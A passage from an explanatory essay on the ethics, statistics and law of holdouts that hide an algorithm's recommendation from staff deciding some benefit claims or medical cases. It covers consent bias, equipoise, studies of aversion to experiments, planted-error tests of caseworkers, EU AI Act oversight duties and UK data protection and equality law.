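Suppose the office hides the recommendation only for claimants who agree, and three quarters of these volunteers have simple claims, perhaps because people with complex claims are more anxious about the result. Unaided staff would decide 85% of the volunteers' claims correctly, and staff who see the recommendation would do about as well on everyone else's. The model would seem useless, although it still raises accuracy by five percentage points.

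The office could avoid this by asking for consent first and randomising only among those who agree. The comparison would then be fair, but the measured benefit would be four points because the sample would still contain too many simple claims. Balancing the volunteers by age or sex might not help, because they may also differ in ways nobody has recorded.

A frank explanation may also discourage people from taking part. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* found that patients were less willing to join a study when its description said that nobody knew which treatment was better.

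Chislett and colleagues think that patients' consent to a holdout may be ethically necessary, even though asking for it would probably bias the sample, because a holdout withholds a risk score from some patients for the benefit of others. UK patients don't have to consent to a doctor's use of a score, but the doctor normally uses it for their own benefit. In the paper's view, whether a holdout needs consent depends on how much harm withholding the score could do.

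### When nobody knows which group is better off

Researchers usually justify randomisation in medical trials by equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. If it is unclear whether an algorithm's advice helps, withholding it from a random group does not mean knowingly giving either group worse treatment.

Equipoise, or uncertainty about whether using the score is better than not using it, is a good justification for a holdout before launch, since algorithmic advice often fails to improve decisions. But Chislett and colleagues argue that it can't justify a long-running holdout, because equipoise ends once the score has proved useful, and there is no reason to keep using a score that has proved useless.

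That conclusion holds only while the old evidence still applies. Suppose the benefits office proved at launch that its model improves accuracy by five points, but each year the model has a 20% chance of failing unnoticed, after which it reduces accuracy by five points. After three years without a check, the chance that it has failed is 49%, so the expected benefit is close to zero. The office would again have no good reason to show the recommendation rather than hide it.

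A working holdout prevents this uncertainty from building up. Each month of good results makes it more likely that claimants in the hidden group are losing something, so equipoise can justify starting a holdout, or restarting one after a long gap, but not continuing one. A permanent holdout must instead be defended on the grounds that the expected loss is kept small and the results are used to protect claimants.

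### Do people object to being randomised?

An organisation may find it easier to impose an untested tool on everyone than to test it on some people. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that this was true for Norwegian government agencies introducing new programmes, partly because politicians wanted to show that they were acting.

Meyer (2015) uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object to an experiment comparing policies A and B, yet accept a decision to impose either one, untested, on everyone. She argues that running the experiment without consent can sometimes be the more ethical choice.

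*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about someone who adopted policy A, adopted policy B or ran a randomised experiment comparing them.

| Scenario | Objected to A | Objected to B | Objected to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving extreme poverty | 24% | 11% | 35% |
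| Retirement savings plans | 19% | 19% | 37% |
| Basic income | 21% | 19% | 22% |

Healthcare staff reacted to two medical scenarios much as the public did. In the four studies where the researchers classified written comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. None of the descriptions mentioned consent.

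*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation, which is that people may object to an experiment because they object to one of the options being tested, even if they have nothing against experiments. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that randomly gives people one or the other. The poverty figures fit this explanation well, since 24% and 11% add up to 35%.

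Each participant had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how people would have rated their less-preferred policy. Across seven scenarios, their estimate was 3.44 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.48 for the experiments. They criticised the other two scenarios on different grounds. In one, a hospital director who ran an experiment seemed to be withholding a life-saving reminder from some patients for no stated reason.

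Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options. In four of the five scenarios, the experiment's average rating was lower than the average people gave their less-preferred policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. So the dessert explanation can't account for every objection. Still, 37% of participants ranked the experiment best, compared with 44% who ranked it worst.

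Researchers have continued to dispute whether people have a general aversion to experiments. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes work by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis that questions this aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that the same team reproduced the original effect in a direct replication. The team's doubts came from six further studies, which also changed the scenarios and the questions.

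These studies used imagined situations, and none covered hiding an algorithm's recommendation from the person making a decision. Real experiments can cause resentment. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa that gave money to some households but not to others that were equally poor, which some people in the control groups considered unfair. A benefits holdout creates a much smaller difference, because every claimant is still entitled to the same payment and a person still decides each claim. But an office that kept its holdout secret could lose public trust if a newspaper discovered it.

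### Waivers, notices and deception

US federal research rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if, among other conditions, the study involves no more than minimal risk, it could not practicably be carried out without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers should tell participants about the study afterwards.

The minimal-risk condition is the hardest for a benefits office to meet. A five-point increase in the risk of refusal may be minor for someone with savings, but serious for someone who needs the payment for rent. The office may not need a waiver, because US rules exempt many federally run or supported studies of public benefit programmes. Organisations also often classify this kind of work as quality improvement instead of research. The risk to claimants is the same whatever the office calls the project, so an independent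 review would still be sensible.

Some trials ask for consent after random assignment. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, a survey of the US public, found that most respondents considered this acceptable, but its scenario involved a common food supplement. In a holdout, asking claimants for consent before the decision would reveal their group. Asking afterwards would avoid that, but people refused a benefit might be less willing to agree, which would again bias the sample.

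A general notice seems more practical. The office could tell all claimants that a computer model advises its staff on most claims, and that staff decide a small random share without it. This is honest about the practice without revealing which group a particular claim is in. The office would still need a plan for people who use their right to see their data, because the silent recommendation is part of their file. Chislett and colleagues say that a patient might reasonably expect a score if one could be produced. This objection is stronger when the organisation has already calculated the recommendation and is withholding it.

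Caseworkers also need to know about the holdout, because it records their performance without the model. Each caseworker handles only about 12 hidden claims a month, so the standard error of one person's accuracy is about 11 percentage points. Using the results to discipline individuals would therefore be unfair, and it would also harm the experiment.

When the office plants errors, it deliberately misleads its staff and uses time they could have spent on real claims. It doesn't deceive or endanger any claimant if it uses copies of closed claims. The office could tell staff that it sometimes inserts test claims, but not when, though this would make them more alert than usual. A completely secret test would avoid this problem, but under UK data protection guidance on monitoring workers, covert monitoring is justified only in exceptional circumstances, which are unlikely to include routine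 quality control.

### Safeguards and their effect on the estimates

#### Excluding urgent cases

Chislett and colleagues think a holdout could be acceptable for SPARRA but would be a gross violation of research ethics for the Epic Sepsis Model, even with consent. SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the next year. General practitioners receive the score monthly and consider it alongside much other information, so a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which can kill quickly.

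An inaccurate score tends to be more dangerous in the same cases where going without a score is more dangerous. Excluding urgent cases from a holdout therefore makes failures hardest to detect where they would do most harm. If nobody has shown that an urgent alert helps, it isn't clear that patients without it are worse off. A randomised trial before launch is easier to defend than a holdout from an alert already shown to help.

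The benefits office could always show caseworkers the recommendation when a claimant faces eviction, but its estimates would then apply only to the remaining claims. The software should exclude urgent claims before the random draw, because a caseworker who could exempt a claim afterwards might do so whenever she wanted to see the recommendation.

#### Delayed display

When the recommendation on a claim is hidden, the caseworker could record a decision, then see the recommendation and change her decision before the letter goes out. The claimant would get some of the model's benefit, and the log would still contain an unaided decision. But a caseworker who expects help may take less care at first, which would make unaided staff look worse and the model look more useful.

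Delayed display also affects retraining. A doctor who sees the score late may still change the treatment, so the outcome no longer shows the risk without the score. This matters less in the benefits office, because entitlement doesn't depend on when the caseworker saw the recommendation. A late change of decision may even help, because when the caseworker reverses a refusal, the office can audit a claim it would otherwise have known nothing about.

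#### Second review

A second caseworker could reread the hidden claims that staff refused but the model would have paid. In the constructed example, a 5% holdout contains about 75 of these a month, and 63 of the claimants are entitled. If the second caseworker is right 80% of the time and makes her mistakes independently, she will correct about 50 wrong refusals and add two or three wrong payments. The holdout causes about 18 extra wrong refusals, so its claimants would be better off than claimants outside it.

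The second reader would probably repeat some of the first reader's mistakes, because some claims are hard for anyone. But she would need to correct fewer than a third of the 63 to make up for the harm. The estimates remain sound if the office analyses the first decision and caseworkers don't know which claims will get a second reading. The office should also mix other claims into the second reader's pile so she can't work out what the model recommended.

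#### Stopping rules and end dates

A medical trial often stops once one group is clearly doing better. If the benefits office applied that rule to its permanent holdout, it would probably prove within a month or two that its model helps, close the holdout and lose its means of detecting a later failure. It would do better to decide in advance to switch off the display if there is clear evidence that the model does harm, and to shrink the holdout without closing it if there is clear evidence that the model helps.

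A fixed end date limits how long the holdout burdens anyone, but monitoring ends with it, as in Dane County. The office could instead have the holdout lapse each year unless someone outside the team approves another. Approval could depend on whether managers had used the previous year's results, since it is hard to justify burdening claimants if nobody acts on the findings.

The office also has to consider people who apply repeatedly. Keeping a claimant in the same group makes the comparison cleaner but could put her at a disadvantage on every claim. Reassigning claimants at random each year would spread any disadvantage more fairly, with some risk that advice on an old claim influences the decision on a new one.

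### What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

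These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether the overseers catch mistakes. An office could meet its wording with training and an override button, even if staff followed every wrong recommendation. The article also doesn't seem to prevent a holdout, since it provides for people to be able to decide a case without the system's output. Testing a high-risk system on real people before it goes on the market is harder, because the Act generally requires their informed consent, which risks introducing bias.

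UK law regulates oversight through data protection. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, which now apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". People affected have the right to receive information, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says that reviewers must have real influence over the decision and the authority to go against the system. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as fully automated.

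The regulator's guidance recommends tracking how often reviewers accept or reject the output, although the acceptance rate doesn't show whether reviewers agreed carefully or out of habit. Its audit material also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive misleading data that should lead them to disagree with the system. This closely resembles a planted-error test, but it is not a legal requirement.

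In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even when a person formally makes the final decision. A holdout could help an organisation show how much its staff rely on a model. But the results could also count against the organisation, which may discourage some managers from running one.

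### Equal treatment by public bodies

A random draw treats similar people differently, and public bodies generally need a good reason to do that. Finland passed a special law for its 2017–18 basic income experiment, which gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a monthly payment and required them to take part. Hiding a recommendation is a smaller intervention because it leaves everyone's legal entitlement unchanged, so it seems less likely to need its own law. The office should still record why it needs the holdout and why a smaller one wouldn't be enough.

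In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability. A draw that ignores these characteristics isn't direct discrimination, but its effects may still be unequal. Suppose the model's advice improves decisions by ten points for disabled claimants and four for others. Both groups would have the same chance of being held out, but disabled claimants would lose more. If this put them at a particular disadvantage, the office might have to show that the holdout was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Hiding more recommendations for one type of claim, as the office might to monitor self-employed claimants, would raise the same question if that type included many people from a protected group.

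Equality law can also support testing. British public authorities must consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics. In 2020, the Court of Appeal in England and Wales found that South Wales Police had breached this duty when using facial recognition, because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judgment makes it harder for a public body to defend using a model whose effects on different groups it has never examined, though it doesn't require randomised holdouts.
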